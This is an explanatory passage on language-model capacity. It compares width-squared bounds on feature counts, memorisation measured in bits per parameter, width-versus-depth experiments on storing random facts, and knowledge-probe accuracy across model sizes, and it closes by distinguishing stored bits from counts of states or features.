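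Several results involve the square of the width but give different numbers. Directions can reach the smallest possible overlap only if every pair overlaps equally, which at most m(m + 1)/2 directions can do in m dimensions, or about 34 million for a width of 8,192. Adler and Shavit's limit on the features a network can compute, m²/log m, gives about 5 million at that width, ignoring constant factors. Hänni and others estimated informally that a network can compute roughly m² features, but Shi and colleagues warn that this is not a theorem.

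None of these figures is a count of the features in a trained model. Far more than 34 million directions fit if the overlaps between them can vary. Adler and Shavit's limit does not apply to any single network.

Estimating the number of features as the square of the width also leaves out most of what makes one model larger than another. The estimate is about 8.3 million features per layer for both gpt-oss models, which have the same width but very different sizes. Growth with the square of the width is more plausible for parameters. If the number of layers stays the same, parameters grow this way, and so does anything proportional to them, which seems to include the amount of information a model can memorise.

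### Bits stored per parameter

Researchers measure how much a model can store by training it on random data, which has no patterns to learn, so the model can only memorise it. Memorising which of 1,024 cities a made-up person was born in takes 10 bits, because 2^10 = 1,024.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained language models on artificial biographies in 2024. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) reports that their models stored about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only about 1 bit per parameter after seeing it 100 times.

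Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small transformers on sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token takes 11 bits to specify, so a sequence contains 704 bits. To measure how much a model had memorised, the researchers calculated how many bits it would take to write down the data with the trained model's help and subtracted this from the data's full size. The amount memorised rose with the size of the dataset and then levelled off at the model's capacity. The table shows results for models trained with 16-bit numbers.

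| Layers | Width | Parameters | Capacity in bits | Bits per parameter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 256 | 1.33 million | 3.83 million | 2.88 |
| 2 | 256 | 2.12 million | 7.76 million | 3.66 |
| 4 | 128 | 1.06 million | 3.75 million | 3.53 |
| 8 | 128 | 1.86 million | 6.49 million | 3.49 |
| 8 | 256 | 6.86 million | 25.1 million | 3.65 |

Going from four to eight layers at a width of 128 multiplied both parameters and capacity by about 1.7. Doubling the width of the eight-layer model multiplied parameters by 3.7 and capacity by 3.9. In these experiments, capacity depended mainly on the number of parameters and much less on whether they came from width or depth. Capacity averaged about 3.5 bits per parameter across all the models. Switching to 32-bit numbers raised the average only to 3.8, so most of the extra precision did not add capacity.

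These capacities are lower bounds, because training may not find the weights that store the most. The models were also tiny, with at most about 20 million parameters. On real text, Morris and colleagues found that larger models memorised more about particular passages, but memorisation declined as the training set grew. A model trained on more text than it can memorise has to rely on general patterns. A deployed model's capacity is therefore a poor estimate of how much it has memorised about individual documents.

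### Facts, width and depth

Newer results show how much depends on which parameters are counted. Basareh and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Paris, capital of, France". For datasets of 45 to 49,920 facts, they searched for the smallest width at which a model got every fact right. The results fitted

width = 2.756 × ln(facts + 80.6) − 10.09

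For the larger datasets, adding about two dimensions was enough to double the number of facts. This exponential growth with width seems to conflict with a fixed number of bits per parameter.

The vocabulary explains this, because each subject or object had its own token, and each token had its own vector. The largest dataset involved 16,640 entities, and the model needed a width of only 19. Its attention and MLP parts had 4,617 parameters, while the vocabulary's vectors had about 316,000, or 99 per cent of the total. Memorising 49,920 objects chosen from 16,640 entities takes about 700,000 bits, so the model as a whole stored about 2.2 bits per parameter. For the six largest datasets, the figure was between 2.04 and 2.19.

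Adding layers helped less. At a width of 8, the number of facts grew more slowly than the number of layers. One curve that fits the data has an exponent of 0.65, which means 16 times as many layers hold about six times as many facts. The shortfall may come partly from training, because every network had the same limit on training steps, and the deeper ones used more of it and were less stable. Basareh and colleagues also required every fact to be correct, whereas Morris and colleagues gave credit for partial memorisation.

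Training methods can change the apparent growth law. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the number of parameters needed, excluding those for the vocabulary, grew as the number of facts to the power of about 1.5. With fuller tuning, it grew more slowly, roughly as the square of the logarithm of the number of facts.

The width a model needs also depends on the type of fact. Some datasets included relations that work in both directions (if Ann is Ben's sibling, Ben is Ann's). With 360 facts or more, models needed a smaller width for these datasets than for random ones. Half of the facts followed from the other half, so the same number of facts contained less information.

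In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested finished models on 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. Across 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the share of correct answers rose roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. Going from 1 to 10 billion parameters therefore adds about as much accuracy as going from 10 to 100 billion. This is compatible with storage that grows in proportion to parameters, because obscure facts far outnumber well-known ones, so each further gain in accuracy requires far more storage.

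Some of these models use only part of their parameters for each token, as the gpt-oss models do. For such models, Li found that the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number used per token (R² of 0.67 against 0.41). Newer models did not answer noticeably more questions than older ones of the same size, although they have improved on many other tests. An estimate of a model's parameter count from its accuracy could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

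### Stored information is not a number of states

If a model can store 2 bits per parameter, one with 8 billion parameters can store 16 billion bits. Models that store different answers compute different functions, so training could in principle produce at least 2^16,000,000,000 distinguishable functions, a number with about 4.8 billion digits. Doubling the number of parameters squares this minimum.

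A trained model is one of these functions, and the number of alternatives does not determine how many states it has. Suppose a network reads one of 1,000 words and answers yes or no. There are 2^1,000 possible sets of answers, and storing one takes 1,000 bits. But after reading the word, the network needs only two behavioural states, one for each answer. By contrast, checking whether the number of 1s in a string is divisible by a billion requires a billion states, although specifying the number one billion takes only about 30 bits.

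The number of stored bits does not give the number of features either, because features could take up very different amounts of storage. If each took 12 bits, 16 billion bits would hold about 1.3 billion features. If each needed its own direction in 4,096 dimensions, at 2 bits per entry, it would take 8,192 bits, and the same storage would hold only about 2 million. The memorisation experiments measure stored answers, so they do not show which figure is closer to the true number.
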